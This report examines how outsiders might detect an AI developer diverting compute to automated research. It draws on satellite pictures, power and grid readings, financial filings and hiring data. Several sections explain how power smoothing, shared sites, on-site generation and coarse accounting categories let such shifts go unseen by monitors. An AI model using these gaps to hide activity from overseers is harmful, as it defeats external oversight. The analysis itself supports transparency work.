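A tighter usage limit or slower responses alone would be very weak evidence that a developer has diverted compute to internal research. The likelihood ratio is probably between 1 and 1.5, because both have often happened across the industry without any sudden change in research. A ratio of 2 or 3 would be reasonable if service deteriorated across several measures while traffic stayed flat, cloud partners were unaffected and the company had launched nothing new. These ratios are judgments, because there is no confirmed case of diversion to test them against. Steady service is also weak evidence against diversion, because a growing company can move a lot of compute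 to research without affecting its customers.

Outsiders can detect an outright cut in serving capacity within hours if responses slow down, and within days at most if usage limits tighten. They take much longer to detect that a developer is holding serving capacity flat while its fleet grows, because they need estimates of both the size of the fleet and how it is split between customers and research. Epoch published estimates of developers' fleets for December 2025 in May 2026, and a fuller version in September. A company whose compute triples every year would have grown by more than half between December and May.

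## Power draw and satellite pictures of data centers

Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, but the chips sit in enormous buildings, some of which draw as much electricity as a city. Anyone can buy a satellite picture of such a building, and the local utility meters the power it takes from the grid. Together, pictures and permits give a fairly good estimate of how many chips a site can run. They show almost nothing about what the chips are doing, and even a good power meter shows this only in part.

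### From a picture to a number of chips

Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the dataset covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers that get less news coverage.

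Analysts first have to find the site. News reports, permits and company announcements often narrow the search to a county, where freshly cleared land stands out in satellite pictures. A data center can look a lot like a warehouse from above, so analysts check around the building for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The cooling units are the most useful for estimating power, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

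IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units also remove from lights and power supplies. The other overhead covers the processors, memory and network equipment that each AI chip needs.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and the model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

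Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. In practice, where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The analyst also has to identify the type of cooling correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

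### The arithmetic at Abilene

Stargate Abilene in Texas has eight buildings full of chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimated the power of each building in six ways, using sources such as company reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW including overheads, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The site's developer, Crusoe, has reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which is consistent with the 147 MW estimate.

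The first building contains NVIDIA GB200 systems, whose chips draw up to 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI applies a combined overhead factor of 1.74 to this design, so each chip accounts for about 2,090 watts of IT power.

103,000,000 watts / 2,090 watts per chip ≈ 49,000 chips

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 50,000 chips for that building. Repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest of the six power estimates gives a range of about 47,000 to 64,000. Using only the cooling model, with its uncertainty factor of 1.4, would widen the range to between 35,000 and 69,000. If all eight buildings held the same number of chips, the campus would have around 400,000.

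A paper from Meta, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), describes a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 GB200 chips, which can be used to check the method. Treating all 150 MW as IT power and dividing by 2,090 watts per chip gives 72,000 chips, which is 13% too low.

Most of the error comes from the power cap on each chip, which satellite pictures can't show. Meta planned to cap each chip at 960 watts, because the same electricity could then supply 86,000 chips instead of 74,000. Each chip would be slightly slower, but the whole cluster would do about 11% more work. Network limits kept the final number of chips at 83,000. After installation, Meta found that it could raise the cap to 1,020 watts, which made the chips 2% to 3% faster without any change to the building.

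### How old the information is

A data center building may look finished before its computers are running. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in a picture from March 24, 2026, and their building permits had listed March as the finish date. But fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two, which suggested that crews were still bringing the computers into service. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running at Abilene, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch then moved its date for the next two from April 1 to late May. That may still have been too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were not online in June.

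In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by November 1, assuming they would take seven months, as Building 3 had from a similar stage of construction. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution picture was then more than three months old.

Estimates for other sites have moved by more. Epoch AI once listed Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power and now lists it at 946 MW, 24% less. An error of that size could easily exceed the change in research compute that an outsider is trying to detect.

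| Source | What it adds | How often new information arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite pictures | Land clearing, new buildings, finished roofs | Every few days if the sky is clear | Details such as fans |
| High-resolution pictures | Cooling units, generators, substations | When someone orders one; Epoch AI had five of Abilene by November 2026 | Whether the computers are running |
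| Thermal pictures | Equipment that is giving off heat | Irregularly, since few satellites can take them | What the computers are working on |
| Permits | Planned buildings, generators and dates | Usually once per construction phase | Delays and later changes of plan |
| Company statements | Chip types, users, operating dates | Irregularly, or at quarterly earnings calls | Whatever the company prefers to keep private |
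| Grid records | Electricity taken from the grid | Many times a second to every 15 minutes, for those with access | Power generated on site |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that analysts need a resolution of 50 centimetres or better to identify this equipment. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so price is not much of an obstacle. The report also covers an objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from a picture. The calculation for Abilene partly answers this objection, but it relied on company statements as well as pictures.

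Outsiders can use permits to estimate a data center's power draw before it is built. An air-quality permit lists each backup generator's capacity, and developers often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the total capacity roughly indicates peak power draw. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest new data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they use at their peak.

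### Capacity and use

All these methods measure capacity better than use. Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For Abilene's 824 MW of IT power, that is about 490 to 660 MW. At the earlier rough estimate of 6% of OpenAI's compute, internal agents would draw only about 50 MW on a campus of this size, so they could start or stop without pushing the total outside its normal range.

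Thermal pictures come closest to showing a data center's use from space. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a picture of a bitcoin-mining center in Texas in which each pixel covered 3.5 metres. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company said the heat showed which substations and cooling systems were under load. SatVu had no working satellite at the time, and the picture was about two years old. It came from HotSat-1, which operated only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*.

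The delay should now be shorter. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* describes pictures that SatVu released in May 2026 from its next satellite, HotSat-2, including one of an Indian oil refinery running below capacity. If thermal pictures can show that, they could probably also show a data center shutting down half its computers. They would help much less if the computers stayed on but switched from serving customers to running experiments, because a chip that draws 1,000 watts gives off the same heat either way.

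Grid records are more precise, but their owners rarely share them, and the records can omit power generated on site. Cleanview found permits at Abilene for gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the eight buildings there can draw about 1,180 MW in total, so the turbines could supply up to 30% of that.

A data center's draw from the grid can also drop suddenly for ordinary reasons. On July 22, 2026, data centers in the eastern United States switched about 3,800 MW of load to backup supplies after a fault on a single power line. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) point out in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that instruments on the grid side cannot always distinguish a switch to backup power from a cut in computing, so someone monitoring the grid that day might have wrongly concluded that several companies had stopped work at the same time.

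### What different kinds of work look like on a meter

A data center's total power draw is weak evidence of what kind of work it is doing, but the way the draw varies over time can be stronger evidence. When a developer trains a large model, tens of thousands of chips work in step. Each chip calculates on its own share of the data, then all of them pause to exchange results before starting the next round. They draw close to their maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle power during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports measurements of this pattern in a real training job, where most of the variation occurred between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

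Power draw at a large site can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3.1 405B model, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

When a data center serves customers, requests arrive at different moments and the servers handle them separately, so they don't all pause together as they do in training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that fewer servers work in step during inference, which makes the fluctuations in power draw smaller. Over a whole day, however, the power used for serving rises and falls with user activity. A service whose customers mostly live in one region will be busier in the afternoon than at four in the morning. A training run continues through the night, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*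 (2026) compares its hourly power draw to a steady industrial load.

Research often consists of many small experiments, which match neither pattern. Suppose one training run draws 100 MW and its power drops by 30% at every pause, a swing of 30 MW. If the same chips instead ran 100 unrelated experiments of 1 MW each, each experiment would swing by 0.3 MW, but they would pause at different times and their swings would mostly cancel out. The total of independent swings grows with the square root of their number, so it would typically be √100 × 0.3, or 3 MW. On the meter, the experiments would look like a fairly steady load with some noise.

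The work of research agents is harder still to identify, because it runs on inference, as customer service does. Even a meter that perfectly distinguished training from inference would put a million automated researchers in the same category as a million customers. The best clue would be that the agents' power draw would not fall at night the way customer use tends to.

### What a meter inside the site could show

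The clearest readings come from a sensor right next to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model.

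The result comes from one chip in one machine, and an inspector would need physical access to repeat it. A meter on the cable that feeds a whole building would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method looks for the regular cycle of a large training run and tracks it as its speed drifts, which happens when a slow or overheated chip holds up the others. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without a training run.

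A meter that reads too slowly or averages over too long a period will miss a cycle that repeats about once a second. In the simulations, two readings a second were enough, but at one reading a second the detection rate fell to 33%.

The biggest weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a working AI data center and had to build their own model of how inference draws power. Their method also detects a rhythm in the power draw rather than training itself. Some servers run inference in regular batches, and chips have power controls that produce their own cycles, so the method could flag a site that isn't training a model.

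A power reading alone also puts only weak limits on how much calculation took place, according to measurements of NVIDIA A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data sit in memory, none of which a power meter records.

### What a grid operator could see

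Utilities usually compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If a training job completes one cycle a second, a 15-minute average covers about 900 cycles. Such records can show a daily rhythm or a long shutdown, but not individual training cycles.

Some grid instruments are much faster, taking 30 or 60 readings a second. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, used a year of such readings to investigate odd swings in power after outages. The swings came from data-center workloads rising and falling about once every two and a half seconds, although they had first looked like a grid stability problem. This is evidence that rhythmic changes in computing can show up in grid readings. But Dominion needed a long record and some investigation to identify the source, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam don't say whose computers were responsible.

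Grid control rooms also receive slower readings, about one a second, from every substation. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose using these to find a training job spread across several sites. Ordinary alarms check each substation separately, so three data centers can rise and fall together without triggering any of them. Their method measures how much of the variation the sites share. If N sites vary equally and each pair has the same correlation ρ, the index is

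(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

For three unrelated sites, the correlation ρ is zero and the index is one third. The index rises to 0.8 at a correlation of 0.7 and to 1 at perfect correlation. The method distinguished joint episodes from normal operation on a simulated grid with three AI data centers. It works with less frequent readings than the building meter because it looks for episodes lasting 10 to 30 seconds instead of a cycle that repeats every second.

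A high index would be good evidence of one very large training job. The index would be of little use for finding agents or small experiments, because they do not need to be synchronized across sites.

### Smoothing and shared sites

Data-center operators have good reasons to remove the power swings that would reveal training. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes an equipment maker as saying that a one-gigawatt facility may briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts. Most electrical equipment can't cope with that for long. Utilities have also begun to limit the swings. Southern Company, for example, allows a site's power to vary by no more than 10 MW (1% of the load of a one-gigawatt campus) at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second.

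One way to comply is to give the chips pointless work during the pauses. Meta's version can make each chip draw up to 800 watts on dummy calculations and slows the real training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the training pulses across a whole region of their cluster. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, describes a similar technique in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. So a site can draw nearly constant power while the amount of useful work varies.

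Batteries and other energy stores can smooth the power draw without dummy work, by charging during the pauses and discharging while the chips calculate. *EasyRider* (2026) presents a rack-mounted power supply that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. A meter between the battery and the chips would still record the original swings, but a meter on the grid side would not. Kimpson and colleagues leave complete smoothing out of their simulations, so their 96% figure may not apply to a modern site that smooths its power for ordinary engineering reasons.

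At shared sites, it is also hard to tell who is using the computing. Cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the user of that site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google could use the same chips for its research lab, its consumer products or its cloud customers, and the cooling towers would look identical in each case. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, a whole data center passed from one developer to another, and counting its cooling fans would not have revealed the change.

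Sharing a site with other tenants does less to hide a large training run from a fast power meter. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detection method still worked when the run accounted for only a fifth of the AI load. The meter would show that someone at the site was training a model, but not which tenant.

### If a full site switched from customers to research

Suppose a developer has a finished data center with no room for more chips, and switches it from serving customers to research. The table gives the likely result for each kind of research, assuming the observer already has access to the readings.

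| New use of the site | Satellite pictures | 15-minute grid readings | Fast meter at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | No change | Daily rhythm disappears within days | Regular cycle within minutes, unless smoothing removes it |
| Many small experiments | No change | Daily rhythm fades over days or weeks | Some change in the noise, hard to interpret |
| Internal AI agents | No change | Daily rhythm may fade over days or weeks | Looks much like serving customers |

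Ordinary satellite pictures would never reveal the switch to automated research, because the developer doesn't need to alter the building. Thermal pictures would help only if total power draw also changed. OpenAI's chip total barely changed during its August reshuffle, which suggests that power draw might not change either.

The loss of a daily rhythm in power draw is the most promising sign of agents at work. A site might draw 80 MW in the afternoon and 50 MW at night while it serves customers. If the developer gave the idle chips to its research agents every night, consumption would stay near 80 MW around the clock. Customers would not notice, but the utility could see the difference after a week or two of readings.

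An observer who sees a site's daily power pattern flatten would still have to guess the reason. The developer might be selling discounted overnight processing, have gained customers in Asia, or have started an ordinary training run. A flatter pattern at one site therefore deserves a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 for accelerating research. This is a judgment, because no one has published readings from before and after a site switched to research work. If the site was already busy day and night, its pattern would not flatten.

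The public would find out later than the table suggests, if at all, because utilities and developers keep the useful power readings private. A government that required a fast meter at each large site could detect a training run with unsmoothed power draw within minutes. To find automated researchers, it would also have to ask the developer who or what was sending requests to the chips.

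## Fundraising, chip orders and financial filings

Utilities can keep their meter readings private, but a company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and investors can sue if those accounts mislead them. Financial documents therefore contain some of the most trustworthy figures outsiders get about AI developers. However, the figures come out slowly, and their categories are suited to investors, who mostly want to know whether the company will make money and have little reason to care whether a chip was used for an experiment or a research agent.

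### Who has to publish what

A private company can raise billions of dollars without publishing its accounts. In the United States it usually files a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of first selling the shares. The notice gives the amount raised but almost no detail about how the company will spend it. Large developers tend to announce their funding rounds anyway, because a high valuation is good publicity.

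Suppliers sometimes disclose a deal before the customer does. In May 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI, was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its large contracts. Smalera (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic's rental of the Colossus data center therefore came out in SpaceX's filing rather than Anthropic's. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is at most about $5,700 per chip per month, or $7.80 an hour, and analysts need such figures to estimate a developer's chip count from its spending. The full term would cost about $45 billion, but Your AI Reference (2026) reports that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, which makes the commitment much less firm than the total suggests.

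Chipmakers' accounts give only limited evidence of which AI developers are getting chips. A listed American company has to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it can often leave out the name. Nvidia reported that two direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Its direct customers are often manufacturers that build the chips into servers for someone else, so outsiders couldn't tell from these figures which developer would use the chips.

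The earliest financial sign is capital-expenditure guidance, a listed company's forecast of what it will spend on buildings and equipment. Google's parent, Alphabet, began 2025 by forecasting about $75 billion for the year and had raised that to $91–93 billion by October. In February 2026 it forecast $175–185 billion for 2026. This money pays for computers used by Google DeepMind, but also by search, YouTube and cloud customers, including Anthropic.

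### Anthropic's filing

The most detailed financial document from a leading AI developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26 but had announced a confidential draft on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), so regulators could read about the company's finances almost five months before the filing was published. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the rules require publication only 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported details of the prospectus on September 29, before Anthropic published it.

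The accounts in the October version stopped at June 30. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too little time to prepare full statements. He expected them in the next amendment, and Anthropic included them a week later.

Anthropic gives a single total for compute and infrastructure, which was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). To find out how much of this went to research, an outsider has to compare it with other lines in the accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $2.4 billion in cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers) and $9.7 billion in research and development. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and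 infrastructure, but it is larger than the company's total for both, so it must also include other costs, presumably salaries.

The cost of revenue is a firmer starting point. Even if all of it was compute, at least $6.5 billion of the compute bill, or 73%, went on something else. That remainder would cover training, experiments, research agents and Anthropic's other internal uses, and might also include free accounts. Epoch AI estimated that research made up about 60% of research and serving combined in 2025. The research share may therefore have risen, but the categories differ enough that accounting could also explain the gap.

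Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,300% while the cost of serving customers rose by only 135%. Its revenue per dollar spent on serving rose from about $1.14 to about $6.80. Better algorithms would have this effect, because they let the same chips answer more requests, but so would a shift towards customers who pay more per request, or chips that sit idle less often. Even if better algorithms were the cause, human researchers could have developed them without automation.

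Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments depend on what is counted. Forlini put them at between $542 billion and $567 billion in the October filing, while Kahn counted up to $750 billion in the same filing by including leases on chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment, a week later, gave a total of $895.4 billion. The gap of about $330 billion between that total and Forlini's upper figure does not represent a week of new orders, although the commitment to Google's cloud did grow that week, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

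Most of the money is also due years from now. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, reports that about half is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter works out at about $39.5 billion a year, so its existing contracts commit it to roughly 1.8 times that rate over the next year. This is a better guide to its near-term plans than the $895.4 billion total.

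Fundraising and chip orders are not independent signs either. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). All three have also invested in Anthropic, so some of their investment comes back to them as payment for compute. An analyst who counted the investment and the order as separate evidence could be counting the same deal twice.

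### OpenAI and Google

Outsiders have OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 only because somebody leaked them to the journalist Ed Zitron. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of that paid to Microsoft. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion as of September 2026, compared with $517 billion for Anthropic. The gap may not mean much, because Anthropic's total varied so widely with the method of counting.

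Alphabet publishes audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, yet outsiders know less about Google DeepMind's research spending than about Anthropic's. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", along with corporate overheads and some legal costs, so outsiders couldn't tell from that line if Google DeepMind doubled its spending on research agents.

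### Why more spending fits opposite stories

A software-only intelligence explosion needs no new chips, so a developer's orders could stay flat while its research accelerated. But successful automation also makes each additional chip more valuable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets this out with the full version of Greenblatt's rule:

software progress ∝ research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

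In Kwa's first estimate for Anthropic, researchers become 2.8 times as productive and progress on fixed compute becomes about 1.8 times as fast. The benefit from one more chip also rises to about 1.8 times its earlier level, because researchers have more good ideas to test. If chip prices and the value of further progress stay the same, the company should keep buying chips until its research compute is also 2.8 times its original level. Progress would then be 2.8 times as fast as at the start.

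A company whose research is speeding up can get a lot from the chips it has, and has a strong reason to buy more. This makes it harder to tell what caused an acceleration. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half once the extra compute is counted separately. Identifying the cause is harder still for an outsider who sees only the chip order, because the company would place the same order to serve more customers, train a larger model, or keep up with a rival.

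The absence of a funding round is equally hard to interpret. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Sacra puts its liquidity at the end of September, including short-term investments and available credit, at $146.6 billion, about twice what it owed under its compute contracts for the following year. Anthropic could have expanded its research a great deal before it needed more money from investors. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* also concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading developers. If so, the timing of a round probably depends more on what investors will pay than on the developer's research activity.

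### The surge of 2025 and 2026

Fundraising is not a good sign of automated research, because nearly every company raised or spent noticeably more, not just those whose research was accelerating.

An observer who treated large budgets as a sign of automated research would have flagged Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, while its valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Alphabet planned to roughly double its capital spending in 2026, but in October of that year Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its research.

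Ordinary growth explains most of the surge. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August. A company growing that fast would need far more chips even if its researchers still wrote all their code by hand. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

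Comparing companies' compute spending helps a little in detecting automated research. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. But Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than OpenAI's, so its faster spending doesn't need a special explanation such as automated research.

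A more promising test is whether a developer's compute spending is growing faster than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 77% from the second quarter, while its revenue rose by 47%. This suggests a move towards research, but the spending included the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Anthropic doesn't say how much more this cost than its long-term contracts, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from higher prices rather than more compute.

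| Assumed price of short-term compute | Third-quarter compute at long-term prices | Rise from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Same as long-term | $9.9 billion | 77% |
| 25% higher | $8.9 billion | 59% |
| Twice as high | $7.4 billion | 32% |

These figures assume that Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter, which is probably too simple. Still, at double the price, the amount of compute would have grown more slowly than revenue, and the apparent move towards research would disappear.

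Based on these two years, a large raise or chip order should therefore get a likelihood ratio between about 1 and 1.1. Compute spending that outgrows revenue for several quarters, without a rise in prices, might warrant 1.5. Both numbers are judgments, and the second has never been cleanly tested.

### How late the accounts arrive

A large listed company in the United States has 40 days after the end of a quarter to file its quarterly report, and a smaller or newly listed one has 45. Fourth-quarter results go into the annual report instead, which a newly listed company can have 90 days to file.

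Suppose a developer moves a large block of chips from customers to research on July 1. The quarter ends 91 days later and the report takes another 45 days, so the change first affects published figures on November 14, about four and a half months after the move.

| Accounts | Days from the end of the period to publication | Delay for a change on the quarter's first day |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report, 40-day deadline | 40 | 131 days |
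| Quarterly report, 45-day deadline | 45 | 136 days |
| Annual report, 90-day deadline | 90 | 181 days |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 118 | 208 days |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 33 | 124 days |

Most listed companies announce their main results a few weeks before the deadline, which shortens the wait, but a change late in the quarter can take longer to show up. If Anthropic had started spending an extra $100 million a week in mid-September, that would have added only about 2% to the quarter's compute bill, and nobody would have noticed until the next set of accounts.

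Even in the slower of Forethought's two examples, an outsider relying on quarterly accounts could miss the first three doublings of software capacity, which take 126 days. Listed companies must report certain events within four business days, such as a chief executive's departure or a major acquisition, but giving research more of the company's existing chips is not one of them.

### What the law forces a company to reveal

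People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. After the offering, investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can.

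These laws pressure a company to report its revenue, spending and commitments accurately, and require it to discuss known trends likely to affect its results. But no rule specifically requires it to publish how many agents it runs, what share of its chips they use, or how capable its unreleased models are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one July week, but Anthropic disclosed that figure voluntarily in a September analysis.

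The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the system of risk factors and materiality assumes the worst outcome is financial. Under that system, a company might not have to disclose a research breakthrough that had not yet affected sales. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that its own research was exempt, though. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan in Anthropic's filing, and he reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A reasonable investor would presumably want to know if the plan had started to work.

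The most direct evidence is in the risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic wrote that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo identifies this language as new, so Anthropic added it within a week of the first filing.

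The word "may" has some legal significance. A federal appeals court ruled against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 in cases where investors complained that the company had described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. If Anthropic had privately concluded by November 2 that it met the definition, writing that it "may imminently" do so would have invited the same complaint. The sentence is therefore evidence that Anthropic thought it was close to meeting the definition, and weaker evidence that it had not yet concluded that it did. Anthropic applies the definition itself, so it has some control over when it reaches that conclusion.

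The warning should be discounted somewhat because lawyers add risk factors generously, since companies rarely get sued for warning too much, and because investors may pay more for shares in a company that seems close to a breakthrough. Even so, a company that saw little acceleration would have been much less likely to refer to its own internal estimates this way. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 3 seems reasonable, which would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of acceleration from 20% to between 33% and 43%. That is a much larger shift than any of the spending figures would justify.

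## Hiring, headcount and the balance of spending between people and computers

A developer that automates its research might hire fewer researchers, more researchers, or a different kind, depending on whether AI agents replace people or make each person more useful. An outsider can't tell which is happening from headcount alone.

### Why headcount could go either way

Chan and colleagues treat a fall in research headcount as a possible sign of automation, because a small team with good agents could do the work of a large one. But they expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation. As long as only people can do some necessary part of the work, such as setting the direction of research, headcount could stay high or grow.

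Greenblatt's rule suggests how strong that second effect could be. On Kwa's first estimate for Anthropic, adding one researcher or one chip produces about 1.8 times as much progress as before, so the company should want more researchers at the same salary. This assumes that AI boosts every new hire equally. If an agent can already do everything a new hire would do, the company has little reason to hire that person.

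Both effects can occur in one company for different jobs. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more highly experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

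People also have to direct the agents and check what they produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, found that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the agents spend more time waiting for a person than working. A company in that position could get more from its agents by hiring people to direct them, until it has agents that need less direction.

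### More staff, but a smaller share of juniors

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). During those 21 months, Claude went from writing very little of the company's code to writing most of it. An outside observer therefore can't rule out automation just because a developer's staff is growing.

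Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the Anthropic study at length, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In an April survey, roughly one in three of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people, as did one in five software managers. Even so, the number of technical hires kept growing. Sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, which reduced the technical share of the workforce from 61% to 56%.

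Applying those shares to the headcounts gives about 120 junior technical employees at the end of 2024 and about 415 in September 2026. The dates don't match exactly, but the number of juniors probably more than tripled while their share fell by a third. The managers who said they were hiring less presumably meant less than they would have without AI, and outsiders can't see the hires those managers decided against.

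According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the study found that the change was especially marked for performance engineers, who make software run faster on the same hardware. One interviewee said it had altered the team's hiring needs almost overnight. Performance engineering contributes directly to software progress, so automating it is better evidence of faster research than a general fall in junior hiring.

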